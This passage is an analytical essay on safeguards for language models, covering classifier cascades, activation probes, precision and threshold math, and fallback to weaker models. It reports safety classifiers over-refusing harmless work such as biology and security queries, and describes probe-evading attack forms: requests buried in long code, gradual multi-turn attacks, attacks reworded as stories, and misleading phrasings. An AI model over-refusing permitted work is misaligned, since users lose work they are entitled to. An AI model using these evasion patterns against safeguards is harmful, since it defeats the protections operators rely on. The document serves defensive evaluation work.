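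The researchers ran the system as a shadow deployment on real Sonnet 4.5 traffic throughout December 2025, scoring live queries without acting on them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the final score crossed the refusal threshold for 0.05% of all traffic, so the second stage cleared more than 99% of the queries it received.

The probe uses almost no computation, so if the second stage again uses 1 unit per query and 5.5% of queries are escalated to it, the cascade uses about 0 + 0.055 × 1, or 0.055 units per query. That is roughly an eighth of the 0.43 units for the language-model cascade, which itself used 5.4 times less computation than the exchange classifier. The final system therefore uses about 40 times less computation than the exchange classifier. Anthropic estimates that it would add only about 1% to the computation needed to run Claude Opus 4. Nearly all the remaining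 computation comes from the second stage, so a developer can now reduce it further by escalating fewer queries.

Perez, Sharma and colleagues compare the four designs, with the cost of their own version of the first-generation system set to 100:

| System | Relative computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 red-team queries | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
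| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two language models | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

Anthropic describes the final refusal rate as an 87% drop from the first generation, but the baseline is the uncertain 0.38 figure from 2025. The researchers' own version of the first-generation system had a refusal rate of 0.073%, which makes the drop only about a third. The exchange classifier and the language-model cascade both refused less than the final system does, so the probe greatly reduced the compute the system needs but did not lower its refusal rate.

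Red-teamers made about 198,000 attempts on the final system over an estimated 1,736 hours. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work, but no universal jailbreak that got the system to answer all eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. This is the lowest discovery rate of the four systems, but it doesn't show that the final system is safer than the language-model cascade, because at the cascade's rate the same number of attempts would have produced fewer than two vulnerabilities.

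The evidence is stronger for the newer designs as a group. Red-teamers found eight vulnerabilities in about 993,000 queries to the three systems that judge whole exchanges, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the old pair of classifiers. For the two cascades, the researchers also raised the top reward to $35,000 and gave participants sample questions with the grading criteria, which should have made successful attacks more likely. But they replaced four of the eight target questions, so the tests were not identical. Finding no universal jailbreak also doesn't rule one out. Participants in the bounty programme for the language-model cascade also found none, but a footnote in the paper later disclosed that experts had succeeded.

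### When inputs become longer or change form

Perez, Sharma and colleagues limited the inputs in their probe comparisons to 20,000 tokens. Programmers sometimes give a model an entire codebase, which can be far longer. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) studied how probes perform on such long inputs in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. Google DeepMind, where they work, has used their findings to build probes for the public versions of Gemini.

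Their probes look for requests for help with cyberattacks, and they read only the input. The researchers trained most of them on short texts. For the long tests, they hid a harmful request before, after or within a large amount of code, and made comparable harmless inputs that averaged more than 900,000 tokens. They also tested conversations that become harmful only gradually, and attacks that another model had rewritten as stories. The results depended heavily on how each probe combined its scores for individual tokens:

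| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless inputs flagged | Gradual attacks missed | Attacks disguised as stories missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 47.6% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% | 5.4% | 14.2% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 43.4% |
| Attention probe, highest ten-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 42.5% |
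| Attention probe trained on long inputs | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% | 35.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, instructed to act as a classifier | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% | 20.7% |

The simplest probe averages its scores over the whole input. A harmful request of 50 tokens makes up less than 0.01% of a 900,000-token text, so it barely changes the average. An attention probe learns to weight some tokens more than others, but the rest of the text still diluted the request's effect on the score.

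A probe can avoid dilution by using its highest score instead of the average. Cunningham and colleagues had suggested this, with a moving average to smooth the scores. In DeepMind's test, using the highest score caught almost all of the long attacks but flagged 13.6% of the long harmless inputs and about 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. A long text gives a probe many chances to produce one misleadingly high score. DeepMind's probe may also have performed worse because the researchers trained it on average scores but then used the maximum. The training method in *Constitutional Classifiers++* heavily penalizes isolated false alarms, so Anthropic's probe may perform better.

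For their further experiments, Kramár and colleagues compromised on a probe that computes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and takes the highest result. It handled long inputs well even though it was trained only on short ones. Training an attention probe directly on long texts worked about as well but cost 22 times as much, because the activations for such texts don't fit in the memory of the training chips.

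Length was easier to handle than changes in form. The chosen probe missed 8.6% of short attacks, 26.3% of gradual ones, and 42.5% of those disguised as stories. Language-model classifiers also missed many attacks. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed a fifth of the disguised attacks, the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro missed a third of them, and the smaller Flash-Lite missed more than half of the long attacks.

An overall score can hide such failures. DeepMind's main measure of error weights false alarms on everyday traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks. By this measure, the plain attention probe has an error of only 3.5%, even though it misses almost nine in ten long attacks. A developer therefore needs to test a probe on each kind of input separately before trusting it.

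DeepMind also built a cascade, but with two thresholds for the probe. The system treats queries that score below the lower threshold as harmless and those above the upper one as harmful, and it sends the rest to a language model. With Gemini 2.5 Flash handling about 8% of queries, the cascade made fewer errors than Flash alone. The researchers report that a cascade costing about a fiftieth as much as Flash can also beat it, although the margins of error overlap. The limit on the true-positive rate still applies, because Flash never receives attacks that score below the lower threshold. Flash also can't correct false alarms that score above the upper threshold.

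In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) tested probes for a broader target. The probes were meant to detect any conversation in which the model's answer could have serious consequences, including medical questions from people with no bad intentions. They used activations from one layer of Meta's Llama-3.3-70B and were trained on artificial conversations. On a varied set of mostly real conversations, they reached an average AUROC above 0.91, which means that on average a probe would score a randomly chosen high-stakes conversation above a randomly chosen low-stakes one more than 91% of the time.

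At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of low-stakes conversations, the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes ones, and the best language-model classifier caught 55%. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that probes shouldn't make decisions that directly affect users, but can work well as a first stage, where an operator can accept many more false alarms. Real traffic would probably be harder to classify, because the researchers had GPT-4o label the test conversations and then removed the ambiguous ones.

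The researchers also wrote roughly 100 difficult examples by hand to see what misled the probe. It marked a question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes, but not after they removed the word "emergency". Humour sometimes lowered the score of serious requests. A phrase such as "responsible money laundering" could also mislead the probe, as could a request for a three-day Barcelona itinerary that ended by asking how to harass people on the street. An attacker could try any of these without access to the model's internals.

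Some of these mistakes may be fairly easy to reduce. McKenzie and colleagues found that adding 32 labelled examples from the setting where the probe would be used noticeably improved its performance. With more examples, the probe outperformed the best language model they had only prompted to do the same job. They didn't give the language models the same extra training, so this doesn't show that probes are the better detectors, but it does suggest that an operator can adapt a probe quickly when its traffic changes. The operator also has to train a new probe when it replaces the main model, because the old probe's weights fit only the old model's activations.

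## How accurate the targeting must be

If harmful queries are rare enough, most of the queries a detector flags may be harmless, even if it wrongly flags only one harmless query in 2,000. The detector may still be worth using. Wrongly refusing a chemistry question does far less harm than helping someone make a nerve agent, so an operator might reasonably accept many false alarms to prevent one harmful answer. The acceptable number depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is and on what the system does with a flagged query.

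### From error rates to precision

Three numbers determine a detector's precision: the base rate b, the true-positive rate t and the false-positive rate f. The harmful queries that the detector flags make up a share b × t of all traffic, and the harmless ones it flags make up (1 − b) × f. Precision is the first share divided by the sum of both:

precision = (b × t) / (b × t + (1 − b) × f)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a system receives one million queries, 100 of them harmful, and that its detector catches 90 of those. For the false-positive rate, the table uses 0.05%, the refusal rate of Anthropic's final cascade in its shadow deployment, and 0.38%, the rise in refusals usually quoted for the first generation. The last row shows the false-positive rate at which half the flags would be right.

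| False-positive rate | Harmful queries flagged | Harmless queries flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | 90 | about 3,800 | 2.3% |
| 0.05% | 90 | about 500 | 15% |
| 0.009% | 90 | about 90 | 50% |

At a false-positive rate of 0.05%, catching the ten remaining harmful queries would raise precision only from 15% to 17%. Halving the false-positive rate instead would raise it to 26%. When harmful queries are this rare, a developer who wants more of its flags to be right has to reduce false positives.

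The effect is already large when harm is much more common. Wróbel, Kowalski and colleagues (2026), in *Bielik Guard*, ran seven safety classifiers on 3,000 randomly chosen prompts from Polish users of language models. Their own classifier, Bielik Guard, looks for hate, vulgarity, sexual content, crime and self-harm, and a few percent of the prompts contained something of this kind. The published percentages give these counts for four of the seven:

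| Classifier | Prompts flagged | Correct flags | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik Guard 0.1B, version 1.1 | 85 | 66 | 19 | 77.7% |
| HerBERT-PL-Guard | 206 | 65 | 141 | 31.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 323 | 44 | 279 | 13.6% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen 0.6B | 581 | 66 | 515 | 11.4% |

Bielik Guard and Qwen3Guard each correctly flagged 66 prompts, but Qwen3Guard raised 27 times as many false alarms. The 66 prompts may not have been the same for both, because the annotators judged each classifier by its own list of forbidden content.

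The formula predicts such results fairly well. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) reports that Llama Guard 3 8B, a safety classifier from Meta, caught 85% of a curated set of violations and wrongly blocked 9% of harmless cases. At a base rate of 2%, these rates imply a precision of 16%, close to the 13.6% that Wróbel and colleagues measured. If 100 queries in a million were harmful, about one flag in 1,060 would be correct.

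### Fifty turns instead of one

A long session gives a detector many chances to make a mistake. If it judges each turn independently, the chance of at least one false alarm in a harmless session of n turns is:

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

A false-positive rate of 0.05% per turn affects about 2.5% of 50-turn sessions, and a rate of 0.38% affects about 17%. Programmers who let a model work as an agent can easily reach 50 turns, so they are more likely to encounter a false positive than someone who asks a single question.

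Turns in a real session aren't independent. If a detector mistakes a programmer's project for an attack once, it will probably do so again ten minutes later. False alarms therefore affect fewer sessions than the formula predicts, but they interrupt those sessions repeatedly.

One false alarm can also make a whole task fail. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) tested this on agents that act in a physical environment, as a robot does. Without a guardrail, the agent completed 61.87% of its harmless tasks. With a guardrail called EMBGuard, which read the agent's plans as text and had a false-positive rate of 26.76%, the agent completed 45.15%. Giving EMBGuard the camera image as well reduced the false-positive rate to 18.12% and raised completion to 50.67%. However, the researchers think the image dilutes the signs of danger, so EMBGuard flags fewer harmless instructions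 but also misses more attacks.

Judging a conversation as a whole, rather than each query separately, avoids repeated chances for error, but a threshold set on a benchmark may not suit ordinary conversations. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) describes detectors that add up risk over a conversation. The researchers set each threshold to catch 90% of harmful conversations in a benchmark, then tested the detectors on about 1,000 ordinary chats with 2 to 16 user messages. Their main detector wrongly flagged 11.6% of the chats, or 20% when they set its threshold on a paraphrased version of the benchmark. A variant trained to ignore the typical wording of each kind of attack flagged none. A simpler detector, with a threshold from another dataset, had flagged all 120 chats in an earlier sample. The researchers had removed chats containing known unsafe keywords, so the detectors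 might raise more false alarms on unfiltered traffic.

### When acting is worth it

Precision alone can't tell an operator whether to act on a flag. For that, it needs four quantities:

- p is the probability that the query is harmful.
- D is the cost of acting on a harmless query.
- L is the loss from answering a harmful one normally.
- r is the share of that loss that the action prevents.

If the system answers normally, the expected cost is p × L. If it acts, the expected cost is (1 − p) × D for the chance that the query was harmless, plus p × (1 − r) × L for the harm that the action fails to prevent. Acting is cheaper when:

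(1 − p) × D + p × (1 − r) × L < p × L

which simplifies to:

p > D / (D + rL)

Suppose that giving a harmless user a weaker model's answer causes one unit of loss, refusing that user causes 5, and giving an attacker a harmful answer causes 10,000. Refusing the attacker prevents all of the 10,000-unit loss, while falling back to the weaker model prevents 90% of it, because that model can still help an attacker a little. These values are also invented.

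| Action | D | r | Act when the probability of harm exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 5 | 1 | 5 / 10,005, or 0.05% |
| Fallback | 1 | 0.9 | 1 / 9,001, or 0.011% |

The operator should refuse a query if at least one in about 2,000 queries like it is harmful, and hand it to the weaker model if the rate is lower but still at least one in about 9,000. Handing a query to the weaker model prevents slightly less harm than refusing it, but at a fifth of the cost, so it is justified for queries that are less likely to be harmful.

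An operator that can either refuse a query or use fallback should refuse only the more suspicious queries. Refusal causes 4 more units of loss than fallback if the query is harmless, but prevents another 1,000 units of loss if it is harmful. Refusal is therefore better when the probability that the query is harmful is above 4/1,004, or about 0.4%. The operator should use fallback when that probability is between 0.011% and 0.4%, and answer normally when it is below 0.011%.

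By this reasoning, a detector can be worth using even if nearly all its flags are wrong. A precision of 2.3% is about 46 times the 0.05% needed to justify refusal. Since precision is an average over all flags, the operator should lower the threshold until the least suspicious query it refuses has a 0.05% chance of being harmful.

Anthropic made a similar trade-off with Fable 5's large safety margin, but it did not quantify the losses in its posts, and credible estimates would be hard to make. The result depends heavily on L, the hardest quantity to estimate. In the invented traffic, 0.01% of queries are harmful, just under the 0.011% needed to justify fallback. If L were 12,000 instead of 10,000, the threshold would drop to about 0.009%, and an operator with no detector to tell queries apart should give everyone the weaker model.

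D is uncertain too. The formula counts each false alarm separately, but the effects of false alarms may build up. Wróbel and colleagues warn that frequent false alarms erode trust and may lead people to switch off safety features. r is also lower than it seems if an attacker can rephrase a blocked request and try again.

Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, applies a cost model of this kind to an imagined customer-service system. A language model drafts replies and sometimes addresses one to the wrong person, so a detector sends suspicious drafts to a senior employee. Munigety assumes that a missed error costs $50, that checking a correct draft costs $0.42 (about 30 seconds of the employee's time), and that 2% of drafts contain an error. The expected cost per draft is:

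0.02 × (1 − t) × $50 + 0.98 × f × $0.42

At the best threshold, the cost is $8.96 per 1,000 drafts, compared with $1,000 if nobody checks them. These assumptions favour intervention far more than the invented traffic does. The decision rule gives a break-even error rate of 0.42/50.42, or 0.83%, which is well below the 2% of drafts that contain an error, so the employee could check every draft without a detector and reduce the cost to about $412.

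The model also leaves out the time needed to check drafts that the detector flagged correctly. There are about 20 of these per 1,000, so checking them at $0.42 each would nearly double the reported cost. Requiring two detectors to agree lets more errors through, so the formula implies that it becomes a worse choice when misses cost much more than false alarms, although Munigety says it becomes preferable.

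Munigety tested the detector on GPT-2, a small, old model, using sentences built from templates, and noted that an operator would have to substitute its own costs. The reported false-positive rate of 0.00 is rounded, so the measured rate could be just under 0.5%. That would barely matter in this scenario, but in a million queries with 100 harmful ones it would mean almost 5,000 false alarms.

### Turning a score into a decision

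The decision rule needs a probability, and a detector's score usually isn't one. Developers often train classifiers on a mixture with far more harmful examples than real traffic contains. If half the training examples were harmful, a score of 90% means odds of 9 to 1 in that mixture. To get the odds in real traffic, the operator has to adjust for how rare harm is there:

real odds = odds from the score × (real odds before the score / training odds before the score)

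Before the score is considered, the odds are 1 to 9,999 in the invented traffic and 1 to 1 in the training mixture. A score of 90% therefore corresponds to real odds of 9 to 9,999, or a probability of about 0.09%. Under the rule, the operator should use fallback above a score of about 53%. If refusal is the only alternative to answering normally, the operator should refuse above about 83%. This assumes that the scores are accurate on the training mixture and that real queries resemble the training examples.

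Researchers often set thresholds without weighing the harm of missing harmful queries against the harm of false alarms. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) uses the Youden index, which selects the threshold that maximizes the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. This counts missing 1% of harmful queries and flagging 1% of harmless ones as equally bad. The invented traffic has 9,999 harmless queries for each harmful one, so the index picks the right threshold only if stopping one harmful answer is worth 9,999 false alarms. That happens to be close to the figure of 9,000 false alarms for fallback, but it is far above the 2,000 for refusal. The paper's other threshold is the lowest score of any known harmful example, so it catches all of those examples however many false alarms result.

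A threshold can fail badly if the developer sets it on unsuitable data. In *Baszta*, Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026) built a Polish classifier and first tuned its thresholds on a benchmark that contains almost no safe text. The classifier then flagged every safe input as crime-related. When they tuned the thresholds on a more balanced set, it wrongly flagged 5.5% of safe text but missed more of the benchmark's hostile prompts.

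Wróbel and colleagues changed their threshold in the other direction, making version 1.1 of the smaller Bielik Guard less sensitive to crime-related text because version 1.0 had overreacted to it. On the 3,000 user prompts, correct flags fell from 74 to 66 and false alarms from 36 to 19. If version 1.1 flags nothing that version 1.0 missed, the change let through 25 prompts that were previously flagged, 8 of them harmful. By the decision rule, letting them through makes sense only if preventing one harmful answer matters less than avoiding about two false alarms. That seems defensible for swearing, but not for serious crime. On a benchmark made up almost entirely of crime-related prompts, the share caught fell from 70.2% to 55.7%.

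### Why benchmark scores mislead

Researchers often summarize a detector with its F1 score, which combines precision with the true-positive rate (also called recall):

F1 = 2 × precision × true-positive rate / (precision + true-positive rate)

F1 ranges from 0 to 1, and it depends on the base rate because precision does. A detector that catches 90% of harmful queries and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones has a precision of 95% and an F1 of 0.92 on a test set that is half harmful. In the invented traffic, the same detector has a precision of 0.18% and an F1 of about 0.004.

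The Polish classifiers show the same effect. In tests by Górski and colleagues, HerBERT-PL-Guard scored an F1 of 0.816 and Qwen3Guard 0.766 on a benchmark in which 43.7% of prompts are harmful. On the real user prompts, their precision was only 31.6% and 11.4%, respectively. HerBERT-PL-Guard had a lower false-positive rate on the real prompts than on the benchmark (4.7% compared with 7.0%), so its precision suffered mainly because harmful prompts were rarer. Qwen3Guard's precision suffered both for that reason and because its false-positive rate roughly doubled, from 8.5% to 17.2%. Górski and colleagues conclude that both sets of results are correct for the traffic they describe, and that neither shows which classifier is better in general.

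A useless detector can score well on a benchmark where almost every prompt belongs to one category. Gadzi Język is a set of 520 hostile Polish prompts, 97% of them related to crime. Górski and colleagues calculated that a program that labels every input as crime gets an F1 of 0.910 on their test portion when all categories are pooled, compared with 0.927 for their own classifier.

*Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, which Artificial Analysis produced in partnership with NVIDIA, averages F1 over three English benchmarks. In ToxicChat, which comes from a public chatbot demo, about 7% of the prompts are toxic, 700 times the base rate in the invented traffic. In XSTest, 200 of the 450 prompts are unsafe by design. Artificial Analysis acknowledges that F1 doesn't show where the errors come from, and also reports the shares of unsafe prompts caught and safe prompts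 allowed. It recommends that a social platform prioritise allowing safe prompts and that a clinical tool prioritise catching unsafe ones. Those two rates don't directly depend on the base rate, so an operator can put them into the precision formula with its own estimate of the base rate.

Even these rates are useful only if the researchers measured them near the threshold the operator would use. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) tested safety classifiers with and without written reasoning before each decision. Reasoning improved overall accuracy, so an operator choosing by that measure would have used it. But at a false-positive rate of 1%, one classifier caught only 13.8% of harmful texts with reasoning, compared with 40.0% without it.

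Many researchers don't publish the figures needed to check whether a defence is accurate enough. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026) surveys defences against attackers who plant misleading text in documents that a model searches. Twelve of the defences were published without a false-positive rate at the threshold in use, and none sets its threshold according to the harm that mistakes would cause. Measuring very low rates also takes a lot of data. *Beyond Red-Teaming* evaluated its classifiers on 100 harmful and 100 harmless texts, so a single false alarm means a rate of 1%. To be 95% confident that a rate is below 0.05%, a developer needs to test about 6,000 harmless examples without a false alarm.

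### Estimating mistakes from flags

A flag rate doesn't show how many flags were mistakes, but it can help find cases worth investigating. *Persona Guardrail* (2026), which describes a safeguard for AI agents in production, treats allow and block rates this way.

Reviewing a random sample of flags gives the operator an estimate of precision. If harmful queries are rare, it can then calculate the false-positive rate:

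false-positive rate ≈ flag rate × (1 − precision)

The smaller Bielik Guard flagged 2.83% of the Polish prompts but had a false-positive rate of 0.63%, because most of its flags were correct. In the invented traffic, the detector flags 0.059% of queries and has a false-positive rate of 0.05%. These two rates are closer because most of the detector's flags are wrong.

The true-positive rate is much harder to estimate, because the operator has to find harmful queries that its detector missed. The invented traffic has only ten of these among more than 999,000 unflagged queries, so reviewers would have to read about 100,000 on average to find one. Wróbel and colleagues labelled only prompts that at least one of their classifiers had flagged, so they could not report a true-positive rate for real traffic.

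After Fable 5's launch, The Register asked Anthropic to quantify its refusals but got no immediate answer (*It blocked us at 'hello'*, 2026). It concluded that the false-positive rate could be above or below the 5% of sessions in which the safeguards triggered. The share of all sessions with a false alarm can hardly be above 5%, because every such session is also a flagged session. However, the share can be far higher for a particular group of users.

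### Who gets the false alarms

Suppose the average false-positive rate is 0.05%, but all the false alarms fall on 1% of users, who send 1% of the queries. The false-positive rate for those users is then 5%. If every session has 50 turns and the turns are independent, 92% of their sessions contain at least one false alarm. Across all users, only 0.9% of sessions are affected, compared with 2.5% if the false alarms were spread evenly. The overall figure looks better even though the detector is almost unusable for those users.

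Biologists were in roughly this position when Fable 5 launched. Anthropic expected the August update to its biology classifier to help mainly with everyday health questions, education and clinical work. But requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, so Anthropic said that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. If patients and students ask more questions than researchers do, an average over all biology queries would mostly reflect their experience.

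Biologists face this burden because their work is dual-use, while other groups face it because of incidental correlations in the training data. Google warns developers that safety classifiers can be too sensitive to words such as "Black", "muslim" or "gay". Comments that mention frequently attacked groups are more often toxic, so a classifier may learn to treat the word itself as a sign of abuse. Google's Perspective API, a service that scores comments for toxicity, had this problem when it launched.

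Górski and colleagues found a similar weakness in their own classifier when they tested it on HateCheck-PL, a test set that includes harmless sentences resembling hate speech. Its hate detector correctly passed only 57% of positive statements about protected groups and between 48% and 61% of sentences that quoted hate to condemn it. These categories are difficult by design and were among its worst. Still, someone who asks a model for help answering a racist message could face a false-positive rate near 50%, compared with 5.5% on ordinary safe text.

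The decision rule doesn't account for this problem, because it adds up the losses regardless of who bears them. An operator could give D a higher value for users whom the system flags repeatedly, but would first need to know the false-positive rate for each group. A random sample of 6,000 harmless queries would contain only about 60 from a group that sends 1% of the traffic, so the operator has to sample such groups separately.

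## Refusing, handing over or re-prompting a flagged query

How much a false alarm inconveniences a user depends on what the system does with the flagged query. It can refuse to answer, pass the query to another model, add instructions to the prompt, or let the model start answering and correct the answer as it is generated. None of these actions changes the main model's weights or activations. A milder action is less disruptive to users with harmless queries, so the operator can flag queries at a lower threshold, but it usually prevents less harm.

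### Blocking

For a blocked request, Claude's API returns a successful response that contains no answer. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Refusals and fallback*, the response gives "refusal" as the reason for stopping and usually names the policy area that triggered the classifier. There are now five such areas: cybersecurity, biology, frontier AI development, attempts to extract the model's reasoning, and a general category for other harms.

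When a system refuses a flagged query, a harmless user loses the whole answer, and an agent may have to abandon a long task. The developer may not notice the refusal, because monitoring tools that look for errors don't count it as one. An agent that hands parts of its work to other copies of the model can also get several refusals in a single turn.

A block can come too late if the classifier fires while the model is writing. Anthropic tells developers to discard the unfinished answer in that case, and honest ones probably will, but an attacker will keep whatever is useful.

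Attackers also learn from each block that they should try a different wording. Anthropic now makes such attempts more expensive. In June, it didn't charge for requests that it refused before the model had written anything, or count them towards the customer's rate limit (the cap on how much a customer can send in a given time), according to an earlier version of its *Refusals and fallback*. It now counts all of them towards the limit, and charges for those flagged for biology, frontier AI development or reasoning extraction, where it says it measures few false positives.

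The charge for refused requests is probably too small to stop a determined attacker. At Fable 5.1's price of $10 per million input tokens, 100,000 refused requests of 400 tokens each would cost $400. A scientist who attaches 200,000 tokens of research papers would pay $2 for each refusal. A legitimate virologist could even pay for a refusal that Anthropic considers correct, because Anthropic blocks dual-use biology on purpose and uses the term "false positive" for requests inside its safety margin.

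When a query is flagged as reasoning extraction, Anthropic blocks it without recommending another model. The block is meant to stop distillation, but developers can trigger it by accident, for example by asking for output with a field named "reasoning". The triggering wording may be in a tool description that the user never sees. Developers can usually fix the problem by asking for a short explanation of the answer instead, so a false alarm takes some debugging time but doesn't cut off their access to the model.

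### Handing the query to a weaker model

When one of Anthropic's apps hands a flagged Fable 5 request to an Opus model, it reruns the request in the same conversation, shows a notice and labels the answer with that model's name. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that users can turn off this switching. If they do, a flag pauses the conversation until the user edits the message or sends it to a weaker model.

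The API blocks flagged queries by default, but developers can add fallback in two ways. They can write software that detects the refusal and sends the request to another model, or they can have Anthropic's servers do this within the original request. For server-side fallback, a developer can name up to three models, which the API tries in order. In June, developers had to name the models themselves, but they can now also have the API use the model Anthropic recommends for the policy area.

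Fallback prevents only harm that requires the stronger model's abilities. In hacking, the two models' abilities can differ widely, as the Firefox test showed, but a flagged attacker may still get some help from Opus 4.8.

Handing a flagged query to a weaker model often prevents almost as much harm as blocking it, and it disrupts harmless users less. This is true when a company offers the weaker model to the same people, because an attacker whom Fable 5 refuses can then select Opus 4.8 and ask again. The decision rule's example, in which refusal prevented the entire loss, assumed that the attacker could not get an answer elsewhere.

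When Anthropic changed the fallback model for flagged biology requests from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, it gave a better model to wrongly flagged biologists, but also to anyone trying to make a weapon. Anthropic considers this acceptable because Opus 5 is less capable than Fable 5 at the long research tasks that worry the company most.

If the classifier fires before the stronger model has written anything, the weaker model answers from the start. If it fires partway through an answer that the user is already reading, the API passes the unfinished text to the weaker model, which continues from there. The weaker model doesn't receive the stronger one's private reasoning, but it can build on the unfinished text. For example, if finding a way into a program is the hard part of an attack and Fable 5 has already done it, Opus 4.8 may be able to finish. When the API delivers answers all at once, the API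 removes the unfinished text and the weaker model starts again.

How much a wrongly flagged user loses depends on the task. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that "What is protein?" triggered a switch to the weaker Opus 4.8 the day after Fable 5's launch. The journalist who asked probably lost almost nothing, since Opus 4.8 can explain proteins well. But Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) claims that Fable 5's lead grows as tasks become longer and more complex. If so, wrongful fallback does the most harm on long, complex tasks, where users have the most reason to choose Fable 5.

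A handover can also last well beyond the flagged query. In the apps, the conversation stays on Opus until the user switches back. If a false alarm is equally likely on any turn of a 50-turn conversation, and the user never switches back, it affects about 25 turns on average. The decision rule should then weigh a false alarm much more heavily than one worse answer. Switching back doesn't always help, because the text that set off the classifier may still be in the conversation. Anthropic suggests editing the earlier message first.

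The API uses a similar arrangement called sticky routing, which sends later requests in the conversation straight to the fallback model for about an hour, as long as they have fallback enabled. This saves customers from repeatedly paying for attempts that the classifier would probably stop. But harmless follow-up questions also go to the weaker model, without a new check by the stronger model's classifier.

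Fallback sometimes still ends in a refusal, either because the weaker model also refuses the request or because it is overloaded and the API returns the original refusal. Developers therefore have to reserve enough capacity on the fallback model for the refusals they expect. They also have to set up fallback on every path through their software, because a call that an agent's tool makes to Fable 5 doesn't inherit the setting.

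### Different fallback models for different subjects

At launch, Fable 5 fell back to the newest Opus model for every subject. As Opus models improved, Anthropic began to choose the fallback separately for each field. Opus 5 now has cybersecurity classifiers of its own, so it would be an odd destination for hacking requests that Fable 5 isn't allowed to answer. The routes in the apps now depend on both the model and the subject:

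| Model the user selected | Flagged cybersecurity request | Flagged biology request |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 at launch | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 |
| Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 |
| Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 | No fallback |
| Opus 5.5 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 |

Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* says that Opus 5 has biology safeguards similar to those of Opus 4.8. Opus 5.5 is better at biology, so Anthropic gave it classifiers similar to Fable 5's. Opus 5.5 also falls back to Opus 5 for some frontier AI development work. A model that is a safe fallback in one field can therefore need a fallback in another.

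In September, Anthropic extended the scheme to cheaper models. Sonnet 5.5 has safety classifiers, and flagged requests can fall back to Sonnet 5. Haiku 5.5 also has classifiers but no server-side fallback, so developers have to retry refused requests themselves. The basic design has been the same since June, with a classifier stopping the request and another model sometimes answering it. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* confirms that the November model still falls back to Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology.

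Keeping an old fallback model limits what an attacker can get, but a wrongly flagged security researcher falls further behind users of the main model each time that model improves. Her best hope is to be flagged less often. Help Net Security reports that in Anthropic's early tests, Fable 5.2 had about 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks and about 40% fewer biology blocks than Fable 5.1. Anthropic also has to keep Opus 4.8 in service or find another model that is useful for ordinary programming but comparatively poor at hacking.

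### Rerouting one request or a whole account

OpenAI used a similar approach before Fable 5 existed. Its programming model GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model it treated as highly capable in cybersecurity. When automated classifiers detect suspicious activity, OpenAI sends the traffic to GPT-5.2, which is less capable in this field. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* says that developers can check their API logs to see which model answered. Notices of the switch appeared first in a test version of Codex's command-line tool and were planned for other products.

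After repeated flags, OpenAI can also reroute all requests from a user's account, including those unrelated to security, according to *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026). This lasts until the user gets approval through OpenAI's trusted-access programme or the restriction ends.

With account-level rerouting, an attacker who splits a task across several conversations can't get the stronger model back by starting another, although he may be able to open a new account. But if the detector repeatedly misreads a programmer's work, the programmer loses the stronger model for everything. Vaughan points to dozens of reports of false positives in the project's public repository. These reports can't be used to calculate a false-positive rate, since most users with no problem had no reason to write. OpenAI expected rerouting to affect only a very small portion of traffic.

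OpenAI acknowledged that its trusted-access programme wouldn't suit everyone and planned to move to request-level checks in most cases. This would make the measure a true per-query intervention, but the company would still need a way to deal with misuse that is visible only when an account's requests are viewed together.

### Adding an instruction or a help notice

A gentler option is to keep the main model and change its prompt. When the detector flags a query, the system adds an instruction before the model answers, for example to avoid operational details or to take particular care with a distressed user. Unlike a fixed system prompt, this instruction appears only when it seems relevant, so it can be specific without affecting unrelated conversations.

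When the system adds instructions to a flagged query, the user still gets the full model's knowledge and reasoning. A wrongly flagged chemistry student may receive a more cautious answer than necessary, but could get a good explanation of the reaction. Added instructions may therefore suit subjects where the model should answer carefully rather than refuse.

An added instruction works only if the same model follows it, so a jailbreak that defeats the model's safety training may defeat the instruction as well. Fallback to a weaker model gives some protection even if that model's safeguards fail, because it is less capable, while an added instruction leaves all of the stronger model's ability in place.

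Instructions can still help a lot with users who aren't trying to break the system, as the claude.ai system prompt did in long conversations about suicide and self-harm. Anthropic gave that prompt to everyone, so its success doesn't show how well a detector would choose the conversations that need it. But it suggests that the model can often do better when reminded how.

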